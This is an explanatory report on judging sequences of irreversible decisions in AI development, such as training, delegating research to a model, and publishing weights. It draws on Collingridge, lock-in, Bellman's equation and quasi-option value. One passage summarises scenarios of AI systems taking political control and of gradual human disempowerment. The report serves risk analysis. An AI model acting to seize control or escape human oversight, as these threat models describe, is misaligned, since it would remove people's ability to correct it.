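# Irreversible Choices in AI Development: How to Judge a Sequence of Decisions

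## What makes a decision in AI development irreversible?

Companies build artificial intelligence through a long series of decisions about what to train, whom to give access, what to publish, and which safeguards to put in place first. Governments also decide what to permit. Some of these decisions are easy to reverse. For example, a company can withdraw a chatbot the day after releasing it. Other decisions leave behind something that nobody can fully remove, and they change what every later decision-maker can do. People disagree about whether to judge such decisions one at a time, by the final situation they aim at, or as a whole series, called a path in this report.

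Many of the decisions fall to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. To train a model, a developer runs an enormous amount of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, until the network performs well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer then decides who can use the model. It can keep the model for internal use, such as writing software and running experiments. It can offer the model as a service, where customers send requests over the internet and the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Or it can publish the weights ("open weights"), which lets anyone copy, run and modify the model.

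### A matter of degree

Taken literally, "irreversible" applies to either everything or nothing. *Irreversibility*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010), points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time only runs forward. By contrast, *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) reports wide agreement among nuclear disarmament experts that no disarmament is truly irreversible on purely technical grounds, because a state that accepts the political, economic and security consequences can always rebuild its weapons.

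Disarmament is a good place to look for a workable definition of irreversibility, because diplomats have argued over the word since the 1990s, though they haven't agreed on what it means. In 2011 VERTIC, a research centre for treaty verification, proposed defining it as "the costs and difficulty of reversal" (quoted in a Wilton Park background paper, 2023), which makes irreversibility a matter of degree. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* objects that the word leaves no room for "it depends". That is a fair point about English, but a decision-maker still needs to find out how hard, slow and expensive a reversal would be, and "irreversible" can serve as shorthand for the far end of that scale.

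Four questions place a decision on the scale:

1. What would undoing it cost?
2. How long would that take?
3. Who could do it?
4. Could anyone check that the undoing really happened?

*Reversible experiments*, a paper on the burial of nuclear waste, counts a technology as reversible only if society can both stop its further development and use, and undo its unwanted consequences. An estimate of how hard a decision is to reverse has to include both. An AI developer can usually stop a service, sometimes in an afternoon. Undoing the consequences is much harder if the service has already helped a customer write malicious software that is now in circulation.

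Whether a decision can be reversed in time depends on how quickly the harm occurs. A reversal that takes two years does little against damage that arrives in two months. The parties to a decision also often differ in their power to reverse it. A developer that withdraws a model can bring it back at any time, but a hospital that built its records system around that model can only ask the developer to restore it.

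The fourth question is easy to forget, but disarmament experts treat it as half of the problem. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), which published the study by Mayhew and his co-authors, the study examines nine steps towards disarmament and estimates how difficult each would be for a state to reverse and for others to verify. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) raises a related worry about losses in general, that even when someone can act to restore the earlier situation, outsiders may never know whether the action was enough. With AI weights, for example, a developer can delete a file in seconds, at no cost, and still have no way of proving to a regulator that no other copy exists.

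Mayhew and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to eliminate the knowledge behind a weapons programme, and New Paradigms Forum adds that building the weapons a second time would be far easier because everyone now knows it is possible. This lasting knowledge makes the original invention nearly impossible to reverse, while making disarmament easy to reverse. AI is presumably similar, in that a company can shelve a training method and resume using it next year, but it cannot make its researchers or competitors forget that the method worked.

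### Collingridge's dilemma

Decisions also usually become harder to undo over time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, built his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) around this observation. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his argument that early in a technology's life, people could still steer it but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow".

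Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee the smog, the leaded petrol or the reshaping of social life. Now everyone can see these effects, but change is hard. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes this difficulty to interdependence, because other technologies grow up around a successful one and changing it means changing many things at once. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how constituencies also form around a technology, acquire an interest in its continuing and obstruct later attempts to control it. Genus and Stirling list the features Collingridge took as warning signs, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in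 nuclear power stations, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. A large AI data centre also has most of these features.

Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and the mistake imposes only small costs that they can soon eliminate. Croy objects that keeping decisions easy to correct costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the price of monitoring it either. Croy also thinks that the dilemma is too stark. For most technologies, what people know falls somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and forecasters in 1990 could say much more about the electric car than forecasters in 1908 could about the petrol car.

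Both points seem right, and the second applies fairly strongly to AI. A developer can test a finished model for weeks before any customer uses it, whereas no carmaker could test for smog in this way. But these tests mainly measure the model's behaviour. Predicting how millions of people will come to rely on it, or how competitors will respond, is closer to the problem carmakers faced in 1908.

### Options, lock-in and points of no return

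Collingridge regarded "keep your future options open" as the same advice in different words. An option is a course of action that someone could still take later. A decision is irreversible if it removes options that somebody may come to want, and judging that takes at least some ability to predict. Croy shows that counting the remaining options does not show whether a decision is irreversible, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number that remain is always practically infinite.

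Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. Lock-in is a strong form of it. The most useful definition of lock-in comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). The philosopher William MacAskill sets it out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-negligible probability.

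Suppose that five different arrangements for controlling the most powerful AI systems each have a 20 per cent chance of prevailing in the long run. If an event raises one arrangement's chance to 95 per cent, that is lock-in. If the event raises it to 30 per cent, most people would speak only of path dependence. The definition leaves it unclear whether a rise to 70 per cent would count as lock-in. MacAskill accepts that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and other path dependence, because "notable" and "significant" have no exact thresholds.

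The definition by uncertainty covers rulers who could change their society at any time but never will. MacAskill considers this a central case, and he rejects the more obvious definition, a state that nobody can leave, because it leaves this case out. The definition by uncertainty also allows for a future that keeps changing. MacAskill suggests that whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligent AI arrives might shape everything that follows, even if either country's government later changed beyond recognition.

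Irreversibility and lock-in can therefore occur separately. A developer that accidentally destroys the only copy of an obsolete model has done something irreversible but has locked in nothing important. The rulers in MacAskill's case could reverse their policy tomorrow, but the outcome is still locked in because they won't.

A point of no return is the moment after which nobody can avoid a given outcome, and it may come long before the outcome itself. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applies the idea to a future in which AI systems seize political control. He argues that the date that matters is the day the people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, possibly years before the takeover. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe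 and rival projects will soon release their own. In another, much weaker systems earn so much money throughout the economy that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In a third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government will take a warning seriously. Kokotajlo adds that people's influence over the risk might decline over several years, in which case there is no exact date. His definition also depends on which group of people is meant, so the third of the four questions, who could still do it, applies to points of no return as well.

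### Three decisions

The following example uses all of these terms. A frontier developer has a model in service and faces three decisions in turn. The training decision is whether to train a more capable model. The delegation decision is whether to let the new model do most of the company's own AI research under human supervision. The publication decision is whether to publish the new model's weights. The tree below shows the possible paths through these decisions and labels the five end points with letters.

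```
START: the developer runs an older model
|
+-- does not train a new one ............... A   way back: open
|
+-- trains the new model                         way back: open, except
    |                                            for the know-how
    |
    +-- people go on doing the research
    |   +-- developer keeps the weights .... B   way back: open
    |   +-- developer publishes them ....... C   way back: none
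    |
    +-- the model does most of the research      way back: open at first,
        |                                        narrower with time
        +-- developer keeps the weights .... D   way back: costly
        +-- developer publishes them ....... E   way back: none
```

The developer can mostly reverse the decision to train the new model. It can't recover the money and months it spent, and the know-how remains, but it can delete the model or leave it unused within a day, without anyone else's help. The decision not to train is also easy to reverse, although the developer can't recover the time it spent waiting, and a competitor may have used that time.

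At first, delegation is the easiest of the three to undo. In the first week, the developer can switch the model off and its researchers can resume the work. After two years, some of them have left, others are out of practice, and much of the company's code may never have been read closely by a person. The answers to the four questions get worse each month, even if no one makes a new decision.

Publishing a model's weights limits the developer's options immediately. The developer can remove the file from its own site, but it cannot recall the copies that others have made or altered, and no inspector could confirm that the last one was gone. Those copies may well matter less as better models appear, but they will still exist. From A, B or D the developer can still reach any of the five places, or something close to it, though sometimes at great expense. From C or E it can reach only C and E.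 The dilemma of control is also most acute here, because what outsiders will do with the weights becomes clear only after they have them.

There are three ways to judge the developer's decisions. Step-by-step evaluation means comparing the result of each decision with the situation just before it. For the publication decision, this means estimating how much better or worse the world would be with the weights public than it is today, taking the training and the delegation as given. End-state evaluation means judging only the final situation that the developer aims at or reaches. If the aim is E, with a fast research programme and a model that everybody can use, the question is how good E would be. Path evaluation means judging a decision by the whole series it belongs to, including the risks along the way and the choices that remain afterwards.

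The developer can reach E by delegating first and publishing later, which passes through D, or by publishing first and delegating later, which passes through C. End-state evaluation rates both routes the same, but path evaluation may rate them differently. A developer that goes through D learns how the model behaves as a researcher while it can still withhold the weights, and until it publishes them, it has a research tool that nobody outside the company has. A developer that goes through C gives up that advantage and learns about any fault in the model at the same time as everyone who has downloaded it.

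## Why judge the whole path and not only each step or the end state?

The argument for judging the whole path consists mostly of cases where the other two methods fail. People who judge only each step can approve every decision in a series and still reach a result that nobody would have approved. People who judge only the end state can treat two routes as equal even though one is much more dangerous. However, a mathematical result implies that someone who judged single steps well enough would make neither mistake.

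### The railway at Ithaca

In the 1950s, a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York. The trains ran in all weathers but were slow and uncomfortable, so many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the railway earned too little to continue and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed the commuters who had been avoiding it. The economist Alfred Kahn, who taught at Cornell University in Ithaca, built a general argument on the case in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), attributing the problem to the different sizes of the decisions involved.

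Each traveller decided about one trip, and the railway company added up thousands of those trips to make a single decision about the whole line. No traveller was ever asked whether Ithaca should have a railway. Someone who drove on a fine day assumed that the train would still be there when it snowed, but every such choice made this slightly less likely. Kahn generalized the case to a hundred consumers who each choose some option x. Together, their choices produce a large market decision, X, but the same hundred people would not necessarily have voted for X. In a passage that Futility Closet quotes, he wrote that the consumer "can be victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which he chooses.

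As a test, Kahn also proposed asking each resident how much they would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the line open. If the pledges exceeded what residents actually spent on tickets, the closure was a market failure. His evidence that the pledges would have been higher was introspection about his own, and people tend to overstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it. Ithaca may therefore be a doubtful example. The argument still holds wherever each choice has a small effect on which options remain and nobody making the choice considers that effect.

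A firm that replaces its translators with an AI model may reasonably assume that it can hire translators again if the model disappoints. But if most firms do this, universities may close their translation courses, and ten years later there could be few translators to hire. The profession would have shrunk without any firm deciding that it should, and no firm could have prevented this alone.

### Twelve releases under a ceiling

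A single decision-maker can make a similar mistake. Suppose a developer releases a new model every month, and each release has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The developer allows any release with a risk below 2 per cent, so all twelve pass. The chance of getting through the year without a disaster is 0.99^12, or about 88.6 per cent, so the series as a whole carries a risk of about 11.4 per cent.

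If every release reached the ceiling, the year's risk would be about 21.5 per cent, even though nobody had broken the rule. To keep the year's risk to 2 per cent, the developer would have to keep the risk of each release to about 0.17 per cent. Tests of "marginal risk" in company policies, which measure only how much a release adds to the existing danger, have the same weakness.

These figures assume that the twelve risks are independent. If the danger comes from one hidden flaw that either affects every release or doesn't exist, the releases after the first add no risk, and the risk for the year could be as low as 1 per cent.

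More importantly, the figure of 11.4 per cent does not show that the developer should have stopped. Suppose that each release brings 3 units of benefit and that a disaster does 200 units of harm. The expected harm from a release is then 2 units, so the release is worth making, and the same reasoning applies to all twelve. The ceiling in the example is flawed because the developer set it without considering how many releases there would be or what they were worth. A developer that weighs each release properly needs no separate calculation for the series, as long as the releases don't affect one another.

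But releases often do affect the risk of later ones. Suppose each release adds 0.08 percentage points to the risk of every later one, perhaps because criminals learn something from each model. The twelfth release then carries a risk of 1.88 per cent, which is still under the ceiling, but the total risk for the year rises to about 16 per cent. The first release had a risk of 1 per cent of its own and added 0.88 points in total to the risks of the eleven that followed, so it contributed almost twice the risk that the developer measured.

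### Risks that build up

Some researchers think that interactions like these could lead AI to cause an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or declines and never recovers. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways this could happen. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system pursuing a goal its makers never intended. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

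If a catastrophe has a decisive step, such as switching on a particular system, then a good enough assessment of that step could prevent it. On the accumulative hypothesis, no step stands out. The trigger may be something that a healthier society would have survived, so anyone who assesses only the trigger will find only a modest risk.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has worn down trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer believe any official source riot, and governments busy with their own crises fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

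This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh attaches no probability to it. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now travel fast, but weaker evidence that they are unrecoverable, since most economies were growing again within a couple of years.

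*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that needs no trigger. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Some of that influence is explicit, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The rest exists because institutions need people. A government that depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army has a reason to keep them reasonably content, and it would lose that reason if machines did the work. Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. For example, companies that need few workers could spend heavily on lobbying, and a state that raised most of its revenue from those companies would have little motive to resist them.

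Throughout this process, every AI system may do exactly what its operator specified, and an inspector who tested each one before release would find nothing wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, therefore treats gradual loss of control as a separate pathway that is unintentional, involves many agents and has no single defining event. It concludes that much of the work of managing the risk would have to happen after release, in how society integrates AI and whether people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

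Regulators mostly try to act before harm occurs. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, criticises laws that classify the risk of each AI system separately. A model that is low-risk on its own may become dangerous as part of a larger chain of decisions, and a firm can split up a high-risk system so that no part crosses the legal threshold. Paz concludes that no refinement of risk assessment could fix this approach, because risk arises from how developers, users, markets and regulators respond to one another.

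Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual scenarios from both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios people slide towards disaster without seriously resisting, which is not how people have usually behaved. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, film and television writers in the United States went on strike over terms that included the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, and he thinks the future will branch repeatedly rather than drift in one direction.

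Jedlička is right that the scenarios are too smooth, although Kasirzadeh does allow for local recoveries. It is less clear that resistance would be enough. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the argument by Kulveit and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If people's bargaining power comes from their usefulness, AI weakens their means of resistance while giving them a reason to resist, so their success depends a good deal on acting early.

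Jedlička's critique therefore weakens the forecast more than the case for judging whole paths. If society reliably corrects itself, step-by-step evaluation is safer than it appears, because people will notice accumulated harm and push back. But if futures branch in the way he expects, the order of events matters even more than in the scenarios he criticises. A country that protects displaced workers before mass automation may end up quite different from one that adopts the same protections after years of unrest.

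### Two routes to the same end

Judging a path only by its intended end state leaves out the risks taken along the way. Suppose a government wants AI systems that can do most scientific research under reliable human control, and can get there by two routes. The fast route takes two years, with a 5 per cent risk of disaster each year. The slow route takes six years, with a 1 per cent risk each year. Judged by the intended end state alone, the two routes are equal, except perhaps that the fast one gets there sooner.

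The total risk is 1 − 0.95^2, or 9.75 per cent, on the fast route and 1 − 0.99^6, or about 5.9 per cent, on the slow route. The slow route is safer even though it takes three times as long, because its risk each year is 1 per cent rather than 5 per cent.

Fairly small changes in the yearly figures would reverse that result. If the slow route's risk were above about 1.7 per cent a year, it would be more dangerous than the fast one. The extra 0.7 points might come from rival states, which would have four more years to build something worse. People would also go without the benefits of the research for those four years. So the slower route isn't always better, and the choice depends on the risks along the way, which a description of the end state leaves out.

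A defender of end-state evaluation can answer that disaster is an end state too. Someone using the method would then compare a 90.25 per cent chance of the good ending on the fast route with about 94.1 per cent on the slow route, and would choose the slow route after all. This reply is fair, and it limits the mistake to a cruder kind of end-state evaluation, in which people judge the situation they aim for and ignore the chance that they won't reach it. That mistake is still easy to make when people argue about AI by describing the world they hope to see.

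Even a refined judgment of the end state leaves out whatever happens along the way that doesn't affect the ending. Suppose two routes had the same chance of success, but on one of them millions of people spent ten years in poverty before conditions recovered. Their descendants might live in the same world either way, but it would be strange to say that the ten years made no difference.

### How a situation came about

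A path may also matter for reasons other than risk or suffering along the way. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of such reasons in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a book about the just distribution of property. He distinguished end-state principles, which judge a distribution by who has how much, from historical principles, which judge it by how it came about.

Nozick pointed out that almost everyone accepts some historical principles. People assess a convicted murderer's position in prison by asking what he did, not by comparing his share of goods with other people's. Nozick added that an end-state principle covering several moments, for example by giving someone more now because they had less before, still depends only on amounts and not on whether anyone stole them.

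A company that controls nearly all advanced AI in 2035 could have gained that control in different ways. It might have built better products than its competitors, under laws that its opponents could challenge in court. Or it might have used its models to break into competitors' systems and discredit the politicians investigating it. The company's power is the same in both cases, but many people would think the second situation worse, for two reasons.

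One reason to care how a company gained power is that a company that cheated to get it is more likely to abuse it. Someone who judges only the end state can accept this reason, because it concerns what will happen next. The other reason, which Nozick had in mind, is that even if the company behaved perfectly from then on, it would have wronged people who had a claim to redress, and it would owe its position to that wrong. Strict consequentialists, who think only outcomes matter, reject the second reason. It is hard to see what evidence could settle the dispute.

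Nozick's account of justice only partly supports concerns about gradual disempowerment. On his view, people who start from a just situation and make only just exchanges arrive at a just situation, provided that no acquisition leaves others worse off. The travellers at Ithaca stole nothing and deceived nobody. The same may be true of firms that use software to replace workers who leave willingly, and of customers who choose the cheaper service. Nozick's principle covers the whole history but applies to each step separately, so a long series of voluntary transactions could satisfy it even if most people ended up with no influence over anything. Evaluating a path therefore requires considering the combined effect of its steps as well as whether each was fair.

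### Bellman's equation

So far the argument has treated step-by-step evaluation as short-sighted. In the 1950s the American mathematician Richard Bellman showed that it doesn't have to be. He was studying problems in which someone makes a series of decisions and each one changes the situation in which they make the next. In a simple form, his equation is:

```
V(s) = max over a of [ u(s, a) + E V(s′) ]
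```

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **s** is the state, a description of the present situation.
- **a** is an action that the decision-maker could take in that state.
- **u(s, a)** is the immediate benefit of the action, minus its immediate cost.
- **s′** is the state that follows, which may depend partly on chance.
- **V** is the value of a state, meaning everything that the decision-maker can expect to gain from that point on by choosing well.
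- **E** stands for expectation, the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
- **max over a** means that the decision-maker compares all the available actions and picks the one with the highest total.

V appears on both sides, so the usual way to solve the equation is to start from the last decision, where nothing follows, and work backwards.

In the delegation decision, the developer chooses whether a model should do most of its research. Delegation brings in 10 units this year, while keeping people in charge brings in 6. In either case, the next state is worth 60 units if all goes well, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the model turns out to have a serious fault. If the researchers are still in practice, they can take over from the model and the loss is 20 units. If they have left or lost their skills, the loss is 100. The next state is therefore worth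 60 − 2 = 58 units with practised researchers and 60 − 10 = 50 without them.

Delegation scores 10 + 50 = 60, and keeping people in charge scores 6 + 58 = 64. A developer that compared only the immediate benefits would delegate, while one that used Bellman's equation would keep people in charge. The second developer also looks only one step ahead, but the value it assigns to the next state already includes everything that matters about what comes afterwards. Anyone who has the correct V can therefore choose the best path by judging each step on its own, which is the strongest objection to treating path evaluation as a separate method.

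### What the state has to record

The objection is mathematically sound, but the choice now depends on how the developer describes the state. Suppose it records only that it "has a new model in service" and nothing about its researchers. Both actions then appear to lead to the same state, with the same value, so delegation scores 4 units higher whatever that value is. The developer makes the wrong choice even though it applies the equation correctly.

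Chess has a small version of this problem. A player may castle only if the king and the rook involved have not yet moved, so two games with the same arrangement of pieces can have different legal moves. To evaluate a position correctly, a player has to know a few facts about the game's history, though not every move.

For decisions about AI, the cases above suggest four things that the description must include.

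| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Remaining options, and what each would cost | A situation with a way back looks the same as one without |
| Accumulated risk | The twelfth release looks as safe as the first |
| Who holds power | People who can still overrule their AI systems look the same as people who no longer can |
| How they obtained it | A company that won by fraud looks the same as one that won fairly |

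The first row includes the value of being able to wait and learn before choosing. The second needs care because a danger that has passed no longer counts. In the version of the example where releases don't affect one another, the twelfth release still carries a 1 per cent risk after eleven safe ones. The 11.4 per cent was the risk for the whole year, as judged in January. The developer should record any lasting effects of earlier releases, such as stolen weights or weakened institutions. If it has promised to keep the year's total risk under a limit, it should also record how much of that limit it has used.

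The last row covers Nozick's disagreement with the consequentialists. If history matters only as a guide to future behaviour, the record can be short. If it matters in itself, the state must include enough of the past to show who wronged whom, and u and V must depend on that information. In the extreme case, the state contains the complete history. Every state is then a whole path, so step-by-step evaluation and path evaluation give the same answer.

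This also shows where Paz overstates the case against existing regulation. Risk assessments could be refined to record how a model would fit into a hospital's other systems and how firms would respond to the rule, and they would then catch at least some of the harms he describes. In practice, though, regulators may often be unable to collect this information.

Bellman's equation also assumes that one decision-maker makes all the choices, now and later. V is the value of a state to someone who will go on choosing well, so it is too high if later managers abandon the plan, as they may. The equation would not have helped at Ithaca either. A traveller with a perfect V would still have driven, since one ticket made no noticeable difference to the railway's survival, and nobody could make the large decision on the travellers' behalf. The same applies to the firms and their translators. Better evaluation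 by each of them would change little without a body, such as a government or professional association, that could act for all of them.

### Too many paths

The most common practical objection to judging whole paths is that there are too many for anyone to assess. Ten yes-or-no decisions produce 1,024 possible paths, and twenty produce more than a million. The number grows further because real decisions have more than two possible answers and other people are making their own decisions in the meantime.

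Bellman's method requires fewer valuations because it assigns values to states, and many paths lead to the same state. Suppose each of the ten decisions is whether to make another similar release, and only the number of releases matters, not their order. After ten decisions that number is between zero and ten, so there are 11 possible final states. Counting the states at every stage, including the start, there are 66 to value instead of 1,024 paths.

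This saving depends on treating different histories as equivalent, but the argument for path evaluation was that they sometimes aren't. Each fact added to the description multiplies the number of states, so four more yes-or-no facts would raise it from 66 to as many as 1,056, which is more than the number of paths. An assessor therefore has to decide which differences between histories to ignore, and can't make that choice in advance by calculation.

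People often handle this kind of burden without calculating. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023) describes strategies they use to avoid weighing every case afresh, including rules, presumptions, delegation and small steps. Some of these take a lot of work beforehand and little when the decision arrives. For example, a rule that a developer may not publish weights until outsiders have tested the model for six months takes effort to write, but afterwards nobody has to imagine every possible future before each release. Small steps, however, are what Kahn warned about. They are a good strategy when each step is easy to undo and someone is keeping track of the total.

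Assessors can also concentrate on the decisions that close off options. If eight of the ten decisions can easily be reversed within a week and have no lasting effects, the other two produce only four combinations, which a committee could examine in detail. This would work well for a decision such as publishing weights, but badly for gradual disempowerment, where nearly every step looks reversible to whoever takes it and the loss appears only when the steps are combined.

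Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring for that kind of harm, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. When critics object that cumulative effects are too complex to track, she replies that a model which acknowledges the complexity is more realistic and can direct attention to warning signs. This reasonable reply only partly answers the objection, because a monitoring body has to know what level of harm should prompt it to act, and Kasirzadeh leaves those thresholds to other work. Paz suggests simulating how firms and users might respond to a policy before adopting it, but accepts that such simulations show possible consequences without predicting which will occur. A regulator could use them to find dangerous combinations of steps, but would still have to judge how likely each one was.

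## What is it worth to keep an option open?

In Bellman's equation, the value of a state depends partly on the options that remain open. Economists worked out how to calculate that part in 1974. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a planner who must decide whether to develop a stretch of wilderness before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. Once developed, the wilderness can't be restored. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

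Planners usually replaced an uncertain future benefit with its average and then compared totals. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having done this himself. The method undervalues waiting, because a planner who waits may find out which future is coming and choose accordingly. Arrow and Fisher called the value it leaves out quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The "quasi" separates it from an older notion of option value that depends on people's dislike of risk, since quasi-option value exists even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes.

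### A release that nobody can recall

A developer can publish a model's weights this year or next year, but nobody can recall them once they are out. Publishing now brings 10 units of benefit in the first year. After that, the result depends on what outsiders do with the model. There is a 0.7 probability that they do mostly useful things, worth 40 units, and a 0.3 probability that they do enough damage to cause a loss of 60 units.

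Publishing now is worth 10 + 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 + 28 − 18 = 20 units on average. If the developer waits a year, learns nothing and publishes anyway, it loses the first 10 units and takes the same gamble, which is worth 28 − 18 = 10 units on average, so waiting looks like a mistake on these figures.

But if testers spend the year finding out which case holds, the developer can publish the weights in the good case and withhold them in the bad one. That option has an expected value of 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 28.

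| Course of action | First year | Afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 28 − 18 | 20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release | 0 | 28 − 18 | 10 |
| Wait, learn, release only in the good case | 0 | 28 | 28 |

The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, 28 − 10 = 18 units. Here it equals the expected loss that the developer avoids, 0.3 × 60. Releasing now is worth 20 units, which is more than waiting without learning but less than waiting with it, so a developer that takes learning into account waits instead of releasing.

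Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the amount as a kind of tax on the irreversible action. Someone who ignores learning would still choose correctly if releasing carried a charge of 18 units, since it would then be worth only 2, against 10 for waiting. Their note corrects another economist, Myrick Freeman, who had disputed that quasi-option value is always positive. They show that he had calculated the net advantage of waiting, which in the release example is 28 − 20 = 8. That figure can be negative. Quasi-option value cannot, because someone who is free to ignore information never does worse on average by having it. In symbols, if X is the benefit of a release from the second year onwards:

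```
quasi-option value = E[ max(0, X) ] − max( 0, E[X] )
                   = 28 − 10
                   = 18
```

The zero is the value of not releasing. The first term is the average value of making the best choice in each case, and the second is the value of the single choice that is best on average.

A year of testing rarely guarantees an answer. Suppose it reveals which case holds only with probability r, and the developer otherwise releases as before. Waiting is then worth 28r + 10(1 − r), or 10 + 18r. This exceeds 20, the value of releasing now, only when r is above 5/9, so the developer should release now unless the tests have more than about a 56 per cent chance of revealing which case holds. (The formula is the same if the tests always give the answer but the developer acts on it only with probability r.) Anyone who proposes waiting "to learn more" needs to estimate r, which requires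 naming the test or experiment that would produce the answer.

### When to release anyway

The chance of the bad case, q, matters as much as r. Releasing now is worth 10 + 40(1 − q) − 60q, and waiting with perfect tests is worth 40(1 − q). Since 40(1 − q) appears in both, the developer should release now whenever 10 is greater than 60q, which means q is below one in six. The size of the eventual benefit doesn't affect the choice, because the developer collects it later either way. The choice depends on the loss that waiting might avoid and the benefit it gives up in the meantime.

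Arrow and Fisher accept that an irreversible action can be the right choice. Fisher and Hanemann quote them as writing that irreversibility simply reduces the benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". With q at 0.1, releasing now is worth 40 units and waiting is worth 36, so releasing now is better even though the quasi-option value is still 6.

The result also depends on how irreversible the release is. If the developer offers the model as a service, it could withdraw the service in the bad case, with a total loss of c that includes the harm done before the withdrawal. Releasing now is then worth 10 + 28 − 0.3c, which beats waiting if c is below about 33 units. So the developer could reasonably offer the model as a service now and delay publishing its weights, even if the risks of misuse looked identical on the first day.

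### Investment as an option

Twenty years after Arrow and Fisher, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their models, as Fisher describes it, a firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year forever, but it cannot recover the cost of construction. The price of widgets will change once, next year, and then stay the same.

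For instance, suppose the factory costs 1,000 to build and its yearly output sells for 100 now, with an even chance of selling for 150 or 50 from next year on. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected income is worth 100 + 100/0.1 = 1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of 100. The firm does better to wait a year, even though the usual rule in business is to go ahead with any project that shows a profit. If the price rises, the firm can build then, with income worth 1,650 and a profit of 650. If the price falls, it can decide not to build. The price rises half the time, and the profit comes a year later, so waiting is worth 325/1.1, or about 295 today.

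Dixit and Pindyck compare a firm's investment opportunity to a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value among the costs.

Fisher concluded that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was formally the same as Arrow and Fisher's. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* found flaws in his proof. It divides Dixit and Pindyck's value into the value of new information, called quasi-option value, and the value of postponement itself, which would exist even without uncertainty. In the release example, information is worth 18 and postponement −10, so Dixit and Pindyck's value is 8. Two advisers who agree on every fact about a release could therefore report different values for the option, one giving the quasi-option value of 18 and the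 other Dixit and Pindyck's value of 8.

### When the prospect of learning does not favour caution

The release example offers only two choices, everything or nothing. Real decisions often come in degrees, and the result is then less reliable.

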